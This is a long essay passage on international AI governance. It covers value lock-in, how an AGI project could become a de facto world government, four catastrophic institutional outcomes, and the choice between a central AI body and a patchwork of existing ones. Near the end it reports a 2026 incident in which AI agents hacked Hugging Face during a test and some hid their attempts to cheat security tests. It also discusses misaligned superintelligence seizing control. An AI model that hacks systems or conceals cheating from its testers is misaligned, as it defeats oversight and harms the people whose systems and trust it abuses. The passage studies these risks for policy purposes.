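A government can start with only some of this technology and still reach lock-in escape velocity, if each secure period in power gives its leaders the means to secure a longer one. Their aims can also grow. They might at first try only to stay in office, and later try to make particular laws permanent.

Permanent rule requires the leaders' risk of losing power to keep shrinking from one period to the next, even as the periods get longer. Suppose that each period lasts twice as long as the one before, starting with ten years, and that the leaders have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each. They would have about a 35 per cent chance of staying in power for ten periods, or 10,230 years, and about a 12 per cent chance of staying in power for 20 periods. The chance would keep falling towards zero. If the risk instead halved each period, from 10 per cent to 5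 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, they would have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. AI might keep the risk shrinking if leaders could use each advance in surveillance or forecasting to prepare for the next threat.

The point of no return could therefore come before anyone has the technology for permanent control. MacAskill even thinks the American founders may have passed such a point. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on liberal principles, the founders will have shaped the very long run by writing a constitution in the eighteenth century.

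Any plan to start an AI project under an interim agreement also faces this problem. The members of a temporary governing board might have extraordinary power for a few years, and they could use it to make sure they never had to give it up.

### How an AGI project could become a world government

The four steps above begin with a dominant power, and an AGI project that accidentally became a de facto world government would be one. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar made that argument for Forethought in January 2026. They assume that developers can align AGI, and their argument has three premises.

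*Control of the specification.* The project's governing board has final authority to interpret and amend the text that specifies how the AGI should behave. Founders can affect this premise more easily than the others, because they could divide that authority among several bodies.

A large intelligence explosion would give the project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that the project might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise its own army very quickly and disarm every other military power without bloodshed. It could also prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. They call these possibilities speculative.

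*No timely check.* Nobody restrains the project before it has this advantage. A private company is the easiest project to stop, because its government can monitor it and take it over by force. If a single government runs the project, other countries might threaten war, or refuse to supply components for making chips, until it shares the model weights. A coalition would be the hardest to stop, partly because it would leave fewer hostile countries outside. Some of those countries might steal the weights, skip safety work to catch up, or attack the project's facilities, so trying to prevent a world government could itself cause a catastrophe.

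All three premises have to hold. As an illustration, suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the board controls the specification, a one in three chance of a large enough explosion if it does, and a 30 per cent chance that nobody intervenes in time if both happen. The overall chance is then 8 per cent, which is high for an outcome this serious. If the chance of such an explosion were one in thirty instead, the overall chance would be less than 1 per cent.

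MacAskill and Hadshar think the possibility of an accidental world government makes a multilateral project more attractive than a national one, because if one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Although outsiders would find a coalition harder to restrain than a single country, its members could restrain it more easily from within if its rules gave them real control. Their note is unfinished and leaves aside many other considerations about whether such a project would be a good idea.

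### Four catastrophic outcomes

A badly designed international AI body could lead to at least four kinds of catastrophe. They differ in how much power the body would need to cause them and in what would make the damage last.

*Entrenched autocracy* needs the most power. It could begin when a joint AGI project gives its director emergency authority over the specification, perhaps because a rival is catching up or terrorists have obtained a dangerous model. The director could then change the specification so that the systems obey the director personally, and by the time the member governments object, their own armies depend on those systems. MacAskill argues that people who seek and win this kind of power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic. Even a well-meaning dictator might not notice a moral mistake, because they would never have to answer opposing arguments. People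 would also have no other country to flee to. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* likewise argues that people harmed by any world government's policies could not "vote with their feet".

*Mistaken values* could be fixed in place without a tyrant. The founders of a democratic project might sincerely write the moral views of their time into the specification. MacAskill and Hadshar note that most beings whose interests matter morally would have no vote in either a coalition of democracies or a global democracy, because most have not been born and some are animals or digital minds. If the founders wrongly decided that digital minds have no interests, an enormous number of them might suffer under rules that the AI enforced exactly as written. New generations have often rejected their parents' moral errors, but that could stop if each generation could choose the values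 of the next.

*A weak safety body that blocks a better one* could do permanent harm, even though it would have little power and might not last long. Suppose that an agency inspects only the data centres that developers declare to it, and governments point to its reassuring certificates whenever someone proposes a stronger agency. The ordinary political forces that protect existing institutions are enough to keep the weak agency in place for fifteen years. If an undeclared project then builds a misaligned superintelligence that takes control from humanity, the agency will disappear along with most other human institutions, but the loss of control could be permanent. This outcome needs no AI-enforced charter or world government, so it is probably the easiest of the four to cause by accident.

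*Permanent suppression of beneficial technology* could begin with a sensible ban. A body might halt some line of AI research because nobody knows how to do it safely, but include no rule for lifting the halt. Ten years later, researchers may have a safe method, but the ban would prevent the experiments needed to prove it. Nobody would see the medicines that the research might have produced, so few people would demand a change. An AI-enforced body would have a further reason to restrict research, because new discoveries create cases that its founding text does not cover. Nuclear power is a partial precedent. In *Will World Government Rot?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson cites it as an industry in which strong regulation greatly raised costs and held back much of its potential. But national governments imposed most of that regulation, and any of them could have chosen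 differently. Under a global ban with reliable enforcement, no country could try the technology and show the others that it worked.

### World government as a danger and as a protection

Caplan worries that fear of catastrophe could lead to tyranny. In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which he quotes on Econlib (2008), he estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He is especially frightened by a scenario in which exaggerated warnings of doom persuade countries to unite, and the union then becomes totalitarian. He thinks the history of totalitarianism shows that people underrate moderation and inaction, because few problems turn out to be as intolerable as they first seem.

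Caplan describes his 5 per cent estimate as a guess and says he has never lost a night's sleep over the idea. The figure dates from 2008, long before today's AI systems. He regards the problem of succession as one of the main obstacles to lasting tyranny, so evidence that AI could solve it is a reason to raise the estimate.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that weak global governance could also be fatal. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but someone may one day draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His threshold for this destruction, which he calls "civilizational devastation", is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade, as quoted in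 *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*.

One of Bostrom's examples is a weapon that gives a large advantage to whichever state strikes first. Every state would be better off if nobody used it, but each has a strong incentive to use it before the others do. He lists AI among the technologies that might create this situation. An effective global institution could ban the weapon and inspect every country for it. Another example is a biological technology that would let one person start a pandemic that kills billions. A single state that failed to police it would endanger everyone.

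Waiting until the danger is obvious may leave states too little time to negotiate an agreement and build an institution, since holdouts can delay both for decades. During the Cold War, most people accepted that nuclear war could start at any time, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. With a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, the time between the first clear warning and the disaster might be much shorter.

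Bostrom acknowledges the risks of his own remedy. The surveillance he describes could involve everybody wearing a device with cameras and microphones while AI systems look for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that monitoring the whole world this way, at about $140 per person a year, would cost less than 1 per cent of global output. Such a system could help a despot suppress a rebellion. A world government would also create a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, Bostrom writes, "it could be game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way.

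He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. He notes that his argument supports only giving a global institution the capacity to prevent devastation, not the power to make states cooperate on other matters. He also suggests that a careful project begun in a calm period might prevent a more dangerous one begun during a crisis.

In "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that Bostrom had said too little about the disadvantages of stronger governance. He also had not seen any data showing that small groups' ability to do damage was growing. This second point is a fair objection to monitoring individuals, although data about guns and bombs cannot settle what future AI systems will allow. It is a weaker objection to restraining states, which have been able to destroy cities for decades.

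Whether Caplan or Bostrom is right depends largely on whether the world is vulnerable. Caplan is right to prefer inaction when the problem is tolerable, but a black ball is by definition intolerable. The founders of an AI body will not know in advance which situation they are in, so they have reason to give it enough power to prevent a disaster and as little as possible beyond that.

### Hanson's objections to permanent values

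Hanson also challenges the idea that AI could keep an institution's values fixed. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that an immortal being need not have stable values. Firms, cities and nations can live for centuries, and their values often change greatly. Software can last forever too, but it "consistently rots" as programmers modify it. He adds that immortality doesn't allow anyone to take over the world, since many immortal beings could compete with one another indefinitely.

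In *More Than Death, Fear Decay* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that most complex systems, including firms and legal systems, decay as they adapt, because each change makes their parts more entangled and they can rarely replace old parts. A world government might decay in the same way.

An institution could partly counter rot by reloading its original constitutional AGI, as a programmer can restore an old version of some software. But the restored system would know nothing of what had happened since its training. It would have to learn about a changed world before it could judge anything, and its values might shift as it learned. An institution that refused to learn would avoid that shift, but it would grow steadily less competent. Hanson is therefore right that a permanent institution would be difficult to build. But his examples are firms and empires, which usually decay while competitors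 are ready to replace them, so they are less reassuring about an institution with no rivals.

Hanson also doubts that one power will take over at all. He thinks this could plausibly happen only if a single AI system improved itself extremely fast, and he has long been sceptical of that. He adds that even a permanent ruler of Earth would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

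Hanson's warning about central regulators matters most for an international body. In his book, MacAskill proposes rules to limit competition between countries so that humanity has time to reflect on its values. Hanson shares MacAskill's fear of lock-in, but replies that any organisation strong enough to enforce such rules could itself lock in the world's values, and probably much sooner than competition would. The same objection applies to an AI body that slows development to keep options open, unless its founders limit how long it can do so.

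### Whether the effects wash out

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that AI-enforced institutions and the other mechanisms above could have effects as lasting as those of human extinction. He wrote it to answer some people who care about the very long run but doubt that today's institutions matter much to it. They think the effects of almost any decision eventually "wash out" as later events overwhelm them, and that extinction is the main exception.

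He also argues that extinction is less exceptional than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would, more likely than not, eventually build a civilisation. Preventing extinction would then mainly affect who inhabits this part of the universe. Anyone who thinks this matters must think some civilisations would be better than others, and so has a reason to care which human institutions last.

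MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, from terrible to wonderful. If he is right, events before 2100 will settle a substantial part of how well the future turns out, although the standard deviation, a more intuitive measure of spread, would fall by only about 18 per cent. He bases the estimate on personal judgement rather than a model or data. It also covers many possible events, including the settlement of space, so it is weak evidence of how likely any particular international body is to become permanent.

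The objection is weaker still for people designing an AI body, because most of the harms they fear would occur within decades. Hardly anyone would choose to found a government that would rule badly for a century, even if it then fell and had no lasting effect on the next million years.

### How much depends on the speed of progress

People who followed AI closely still disagreed in 2026 about what rapid progress would look like. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, believes the world is in the early stages of the singularity, which he defines as the period when science and technology advance faster than humans can make sense of them. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) accepts that AI will be very powerful but doubts that AGI is a well-defined concept. He expects systems to improve along a continuum, with no single point at which AGI arrives.

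If Cowen is right, it may be hard to say which project built AGI first, and the leader at any moment might have only a modest advantage. Clark's view is compatible with this, because science could advance faster than anyone can follow while several competing developers remain close together, so that no single project could dominate the rest.

In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* (2025), MacAskill put the chance of an intelligence explosion beginning within ten years at more than one in three. Anthropic has since pointed to internal evidence that its models could train their own successors. That evidence makes an explosion more likely, but it does not show how large one company's lead would become.

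AI-enforced institutions depend much less on how fast AI progresses. Two governments could align their AI-run armies with a treaty many years after AGI had spread to every large country, and a coalition could do the same with its charter. Slower progress would give them more time to find mistakes in the text before AI began enforcing it.

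## Deciding whether to create a central body

Governments have to decide whether AI needs a central body before they argue about its voting rules or expiry date. Cihon and colleagues examined what earlier international regimes had gained and lost by centralising. Political power and efficiency favoured a central body, while slowness and the difficulty of getting many states to accept strict rules counted against one. Forum shopping and policy coordination could count either way. Cihon and colleagues left open the scope of such a body, which might cover only the most dangerous uses of AI, or only an input such as large-scale computing power.

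### Power and efficiency

A strong central body can get states to follow common rules. The WTO made equal treatment of all its members the basis of international trade. But members of overlapping environmental treaties do not have to defer to the UN Environment Programme. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons to replace ozone-depleting chemicals, although hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases. Its members resolved this contradiction only with the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which will take a long time to implement.

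AI bodies could contradict one another in the same way. One might encourage developers to publish model weights so that poorer countries can use them, while another tries to keep dangerous weights from spreading. A central body could settle the conflict sooner. If it also employed people to anticipate new risks, it would have the authority to act on their warnings. But the members of the Montreal Protocol eventually fixed their mistake without a central authority, and a powerful body can spread its own mistakes. Just as environmental negotiators avoided conflict with WTO rules, AI negotiators might avoid a sensible safety rule because it conflicts with a bad rule set by the central body.

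Centralisation also saves money, which makes it easier for small governments and campaign groups to take part. States have signed hundreds of environmental agreements, a situation lawyers call "treaty congestion". Each agreement has its own meetings, reports and secretariat, so these smaller participants cannot follow them all. Separate AI bodies would also each have to hire machine-learning specialists, who are scarce. Large AI companies can afford to attend every meeting, and they will find it easier to shape the rules if their critics cannot afford to attend.

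### Slowness and brittleness

Nineteen countries needed eight months in 1947 to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The Uruguay Round began in 1986, and its 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Cihon and colleagues expect AI talks to be especially slow because a few states have much more at stake than the rest, and because companies know far more about the technology than most governments do.

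The tariff figures are better evidence about the effect of the number of parties than about the effect of centralisation. Nineteen countries form 171 pairs, while the 125 in the later round form 7,750. The later round also covered services and intellectual property and created the WTO. So a central body with a dozen members might be quick to set up.

Recent AI agreements suggest that the strength of the obligations matters too. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. By October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, but only the European Union had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. China's premier proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement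 within a year. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reported that WAICO's priorities are to train people, match suppliers of AI with users and support the UN. These priorities probably require little of most members.

A central body can be brittle, meaning that it fails to adapt and then breaks. One cause is regulatory capture, since lobbyists have only one body to target. Critics accused the World Health Organization, for example, of giving companies undue influence over its response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic. But if governance is split across many forums, powerful states and companies can send representatives to all of them, while weaker ones cannot.

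Cihon and colleagues add that a patchwork fails completely only if all its parts fail at once. Suppose five bodies each have a one in five chance of failing, independently. If any one of them could do the whole job, the chance that nobody does it would be about one in 3,000. But if each body covers a different danger, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one danger goes uncovered. Real AI bodies also depend on the same governments for money and the same companies for information, so they would often fail together. A patchwork is therefore safer mainly where its members duplicate one another's work, and centralisation would remove that duplication.

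### Strict rules or wide membership

Every international agreement involves a choice between having many members and imposing demanding obligations. The negotiators of the Paris Agreement expected the US Senate to reject a treaty with strong obligations, so they let each country set its own pledge and submit it for review. This allowed a president to join without the Senate's approval. Every party ended up with weaker obligations, and the United States later left anyway.

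This choice would be especially hard for a central AI body, because the states that lead in AI are among those least willing to accept limits on it. One response is to start with a critical mass of willing states. Another is to divide the subject into several treaties, so that a major power can accept one without accepting all of them. For military AI, separate treaties might cover testing standards, liability and limits on use. Climate policy offers a disputed precedent. Some scholars think the US-led Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate helped, because it got voluntary commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind.

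Choosing broad membership over strict rules makes it more likely that a weak body will block a better one, because broad membership looks like success. When a strict body has few members, the gap in membership is obvious, so the pressure to do more continues.

### Forum shopping and coordination

Forum shopping means choosing whichever international body is most likely to give the desired result. Rich countries did this with intellectual property. They resisted attempts to deal with it in the UN Conference on Trade and Development, pushed it to the World Intellectual Property Organization, and then moved it to the WTO over developing countries' protests. The United States has led most successful moves of this kind.

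Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, but the United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019. Negotiations moved to the OECD and led to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which 15 founding members launched in 2020. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) judged in *Global AI governance* that GPAI had made little progress towards agreement on meaningful governance.

Moving to another forum can also rescue a stalled reform. Campaigners and sympathetic governments gave up on banning landmines through the UN's conventional weapons talks and negotiated the Ottawa Treaty outside them. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have threatened to do the same. To protect a new AI body, its founders might forbid members from working on the subject in other forums. This would stop powerful states from evading the body's rules, but it would also remove the easiest way to get around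 a bad design.

Separate bodies can coordinate without a central authority. Members of the UN climate convention, for example, have asked other organisations to reduce greenhouse gas emissions in their own fields, and several have tried. Scholars who favour "polycentric" governance, with many centres of decision, think such arrangements can be more creative, because different bodies try different policies and learn from the results. Cihon and colleagues are unsure whether this will work for AI, because a few states and companies hold most of the computing power and expertise and can choose to support only the bodies that suit them.

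### Why the answer depends on design

Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be better than a patchwork of institutions, but that a badly designed one could be worse if it became locked in. A longer journal version, *Fragmentation and the Future*, applies the argument to high-level machine intelligence (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people) and reaches the same conclusion.

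A working amendment rule can justify creating a central body that would otherwise be too risky. Suppose a good central body would be worth 100, the existing patchwork 40, and a bad central body nothing. If nobody could repair a bad design, creating a central body would be worthwhile only if the chance of a good design were above 40 per cent. If members could repair a bad design a quarter of the time, a chance above 20 per cent would be enough.

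They also question whether a central body would help at all, since the obstacle may be geopolitical. The International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the WTO are powerful central bodies, but the United States supported them from the beginning, and their power may simply reflect its own. States with a technological lead have broadly opposed a ban on autonomous weapons and a convention on cyberwarfare. A new organisation would not change their interests, and setting it up would use diplomatic time that existing bodies need.

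### Building on the existing patchwork

In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick argue that a regime complex suits AI and is not just the default if governments fail to agree on something better. They give three reasons. First, governments need to make progress on several problems at once, such as understanding the science, widening access and limiting military uses, and different organisations can specialise in each. Second, membership can vary with the problem, so nearly every state might discuss access to AI while a few capable states deal with its most dangerous uses. Third, governments can begin with voluntary commitments instead of waiting years for a treaty, and can update them as the technology changes.

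The second reason is the strongest with respect to lock-in. A state that objects to one body's rules can still cooperate through another, and one body's failure need not discredit the rest. But Klein and Patrick acknowledge that nobody directs a regime complex, so it can leave gaps, and that dissatisfied states can create rival bodies to undermine existing ones. They think this is especially common between adversaries such as the United States and China. They cite cyberspace as a bad outcome, where disagreement among the major powers has left governance extremely fragmented. They recommend that countries agree on shared principles early and include rivals where possible, as Britain did when it invited China to its AI Safety Summit in 2023.

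Roberts and colleagues are more critical of the existing bodies, which they call a "weak regime complex". Fewer than a quarter of the states that adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics had worked with UNESCO to implement its policy tools. G20 members all endorse fairness in AI but interpret it very differently. Technical standards bodies have been more productive, but they depend on companies, which have little to gain from strict rules.

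They nevertheless want to strengthen these organisations and the links between them, because a new one would face the same two obstacles. The first is mistrust between states that see AI as a source of economic and military advantage. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, for example, a Chinese delegate complained that US chip export controls were harming the prospects for cooperation. The second is the poor condition of international institutions, which have more members and harder problems than their founders planned for. Each new organisation risks adding another overlapping mandate.

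This is a good argument against an ambitious world agency that lacks the support of the main powers. It is a weaker answer to lock-in, because stronger versions of today's bodies would keep today's voting rules. A UN body with new powers over AI might have to answer to the Security Council, where five members hold vetoes. Roberts and colleagues observe that the capacity to develop and regulate AI is so concentrated that an agreement between China, the European Union and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks. If so, a small new agreement might achieve more than stronger links among many large organisations.

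### Joint development or open investment

MacAskill argues for a multilateral AGI project because one country's project might otherwise gain a decisive lead. Nobody could then enforce a treaty against the leader to protect foreign governments, whereas joint ownership would give those governments a say before the lead exists. The argument is strongest if an intelligence explosion is likely and governments would otherwise take over AI development in their own countries. But an international body that builds AI carries a greater lock-in risk than one that doesn't.

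*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI development to companies and opening their ownership to investors worldwide. The model combines wide international shareholding, protection against expropriation, stronger corporate governance, a government framework for responsible AI, and whatever international agreements prove feasible. Bostrom does not have great confidence in the model, but wants a developed version of something close to the present system to compare with more radical plans.

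In his most detailed example, a single listed company based in the United States leads the development of AGI. Foreign governments and citizens can buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. The US government can still block unsafe products or stop development, but it promises not to nationalise the company or force foreign owners to sell. The company puts many of its data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its promise. Another version has several competing companies.

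Bostrom's main argument is that investors and courts already understand property rights, while a new international organisation would be untested. Foreign elites with shares in the company would have less reason to sabotage it or race against it. Governments could also adopt this approach immediately. An international project might take years to negotiate, and would then have to keep secrets among staff from nearly 200 countries. As far as Bostrom knew in 2025, no international organisation or national government was running a frontier AGI project.

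Bostrom also argues that open investment would be fairer than a national project. The United States has about 4.2 per cent of the world's people, so nationalisation would exclude the other 95.8 per cent. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96, while he estimates that worldwide share ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92. Open investment is therefore slightly less unequal on this measure, but both are extremely unequal. The comparison does not cover a UN project, which Bostrom accepts could in principle include more people, though he doubts that powerful states would allow one.

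People can also own most of a company's shares without controlling it. As an illustration, Bostrom suggests three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If 90 per cent of shares were in the first class, 9 per cent in the second and 1 per cent in the third, the third class would carry about 85 per cent of the votes. He says voting rights should ideally be widely distributed too, but founders who reserved the third class for themselves could keep control while the rest of the world bought most of the shares.

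The model's protection against expropriation is a deliberate form of lock-in, which reassures investors because later governments would find it hard to go back on earlier promises. Bostrom intends the arrangement only for the period before full superintelligence, and hopes that better-informed leaders will reform it afterwards. By then, the shareholders might be the richest and best-connected people in the world, with strong reasons to resist. The model is compatible with an international regulator, however, so founders who reject a joint AGI project could still create a central body to set safety rules and check compliance.

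### The cost of waiting

Governments that wait will know more about AI, but they may have less power over it. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. Early on, nobody understands a technology well enough to regulate it wisely, but by the time its effects are clear, companies, customers and armies depend on it and resist change.

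The UN's scientific panel on AI described the same difficulty in its first report, warning that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The dilemma is worse for an international body than for a national regulator, because the states that gain most from AI while others wait can refuse to join. Cihon and colleagues also warn that during slow negotiations, some states or companies may establish practices that others later have to accept.

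The earlier example can be extended to the choice between acting now and waiting. Suppose founders who act now have a 50 per cent chance of a good design. Waiting two years would raise that to 70 per cent if a central body is still created, but there is a 40 per cent chance that the leading states will no longer agree to one, which would leave the patchwork in place. If nobody can repair a bad design, acting now is worth 50 on average and waiting is worth 58. If members can repair a bad design a quarter of the time, both are worth 62.5, before counting any harm during the two years. Making the body easier to correct therefore reduces the advantage of waiting. Real founders won't have such precise figures, but they can ask whether they are delaying to learn something specific or only because agreement is difficult.

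Waiting can also lead to lock-in. If two groups of countries adopt incompatible technical standards, companies will build products to fit one or the other, and any later merger of the standards will force one side to rebuild. The split can become hard to reverse without anyone having chosen it. More seriously, one state's companies could gain such a lead during the delay that other governments have nothing left to bargain with. States can create a central body later only if several of them still have enough power to negotiate, so going without one is not always the reversible option that opponents of a central body sometimes take it to be.

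### Whether the existing bodies are enough

Cihon and colleagues expected fragmentation to persist for some time, and proposed a three-part test of whether it was adequate:

- *Conflict*: how far the principles and rules of different bodies contradict one another.
- *Coordination*: whether the bodies work together and reinforce one another's rules.
- *Catalyst*: whether they organise themselves to fill gaps before problems become serious.

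Researchers could survey experts, map which bodies cite one another, and use language-processing software to look for contradictions in the bodies' documents. The OECD's AI observatory or a board of UN agency heads could review the results regularly. The test has no set threshold for passing, so applying it to the bodies that existed in December 2026 takes some judgement.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 that assessed seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights. Governments then held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July (Tehran Times, *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO*). The panel provides evidence and the Dialogue a place to talk, but neither can impose rules on states or companies. A network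 of national AI safety institutes, which began in 2024 with ten members, not including China, works on methods for testing AI systems.

WAICO had 37 signatories by 31 July 2026, including eight countries that signed on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). No country had formally announced that it would join until the signing ceremony in Shanghai on 16 July (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). A council takes the decisions and a secretariat carries them out, but SESEC reported after the signing that the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance. The next few months may therefore be the easiest time for its members to correct its design.

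There has been little open conflict between these bodies so far, partly because few AI bodies make rules strict enough to contradict anyone else's. WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), but supporting the UN is one of its stated priorities. Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative China launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

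That could change. WAICO's functions include harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source AI, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). The leaders' call of September 2026 proposes another institution, which would convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. If a developer wanted to publish the weights of a system above such a threshold, the two bodies might give governments opposite advice. SESEC also says it is an open question whether WAICO's members will develop standards together or adopt China's.

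Coordination is better within groups of like-minded countries than between them. The OECD's principles guide GPAI (2026), and the G7 used both organisations' work when it drew up its own process. But of the 37 countries that had signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July, only Georgia is also among the 21 signatories of the Council of Europe's convention. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the divide, because many countries have signed neither. The UN is one of the few places where members of both groups regularly discuss AI. Its panel published its report in time for the Geneva meeting, but the UN's new bodies are only advisory.

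The *catalyst* test is the hardest to pass, as an incident in 2026 shows. Between May and July, AI agents hacked the online platform Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI had started. On 21 September the UN panel published a brief on the incident, which dpa-AFX summarised in *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some had concealed their attempts to cheat in security tests. The brief was a fast and useful response for an international panel in its first year. But neither the panel nor any other international body could have inspected the test beforehand or required OpenAI to change it afterwards.

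The leaders issued their September call on the day of the brief. The existing bodies had therefore helped governments notice the gap, but by December nobody had filled it. An essay on Völkerrechtsblog proposes giving WAICO the authority to monitor compliance with common safety standards, but monitoring is not among the three priorities its members have chosen. In 2020 Cihon and colleagues listed high-level machine intelligence among the problems that international law did not clearly cover. It was a distant prospect for most governments at the time but has since become urgent.

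On this evidence, the case for centralisation is strong for verifying the safety of the most capable AI systems. It is much weaker for research, training or general principles, where several bodies can work in parallel without much harm. The United States and China may refuse to join a verification body, however good its charter. But to begin work, it would need only the few states where developers train the most capable systems. If its founders limited it to verification and left everything else to existing organisations, a mistake in its charter would do less damage.

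## Choosing the body's functions and limiting its mandate

Founders who decide to create a central body must write its mandate, the part of the charter that lists what it may do. Each extra function might do some good, but it also gives later governments more to correct if the design turns out badly. Some functions are much easier to reverse than others.

### What superintelligence demands of an institution

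In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) proposed functional criteria that do not depend on one moral theory. They asked how the prospect of superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever those priorities are now. For example, governments that disagree about foreign aid might all have reason to give more if AI made them so rich that aid cost them almost nothing. The criteria fall into four groups.

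*Efficiency* concerns the total benefit available. An institution should help safe AI arrive reasonably soon, encourage developers to use the best safety techniques, and keep order during rapid change. It should also allow for "conditional stabilization", which means that if a coordination failure would otherwise lead to catastrophe, somebody can take drastic action in time, such as suppressing a dangerous technology or starting intensive global surveillance. This criterion conflicts most directly with avoiding lock-in, because a body with such powers would be very hard to remove.

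*Allocation* concerns who gets the benefits and the power. Superintelligence would endanger everyone, including people who have never heard of AI, so fairness requires that everyone share in the gains. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn calculate that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5 per cent of its output could pay every person $40,000 a year. At that level of wealth, ensuring that some of it is shared matters more than maximising how much is shared. They also want continuity, so that wealth and power do not become needlessly concentrated or change hands at random. A body that pursued continuity too strictly would lock in today's distribution of power.

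*Population* concerns the creation of new beings, especially digital minds. An institution should prevent mistreatment of any that are sentient and coordinate decisions about how many to create. If each digital mind had a vote, for instance, people could gain political power by paying for copies that shared their opinions. Nobody knows yet which AI systems, if any, will be sentient, so founders can do little more than ensure the body can take up the question later.

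*Process* concerns how people make decisions. Decision-makers need technical understanding and enough humility to abandon a mistaken plan. They may also need to make constitutional changes much faster than states usually negotiate and ratify treaties, though this speed would make a charter easier to hijack as well as easier to correct. The process must also protect consent and accountability, which could mean little if an AI system could persuade almost anyone of almost anything.

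### Models for an international AI body

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, turned from general criteria to particular organisations. They listed eight functions: safety research, scientific consensus, building frontier AI, widening access to it, setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. They then grouped these into four model institutions. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models. The two schemes roughly match:

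| Main function | Four-model scheme | Seven-model scheme | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific consensus-building | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
| Standard-setting | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Political consensus-building and norm-setting; coordination of policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) |
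| Enforcement | Advanced AI Governance Organization, if it monitors compliance | Enforcement of standards or restrictions; stabilization and emergency response | IAEA |
| Joint development | AI Safety Project; Frontier AI Collaborative, if it builds its own systems | International joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory |
| Benefit-sharing | Frontier AI Collaborative | Distribution of benefits or access | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries |

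The seven-model scheme has a separate category for emergency response and distinguishes agreement about the science from agreement about what to do. Ho and colleagues do not argue that their grouping is the best one. Maas and Villalobos add that governments could rely on national laws that affect other countries, apply existing international law, or adapt existing organisations. They do not say what rules should govern changes to a new body's mandate, the most important question for lock-in.

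### What each function could lock in

Scientific assessment is the easiest function to reverse because a panel's reports bind nobody and scientists who disagree can publish their own. The main danger is that an early description of the problem becomes the official one, and governments then interpret later evidence to fit it. This is more likely when there is little research. A recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, while Ho and colleagues found relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI in 2023. Maas and Villalobos report a related objection, that almost two decades of international scientific assessments preceded the IPCC. A less formal panel might revise its conclusions more quickly, but governments might also ignore it more easily.

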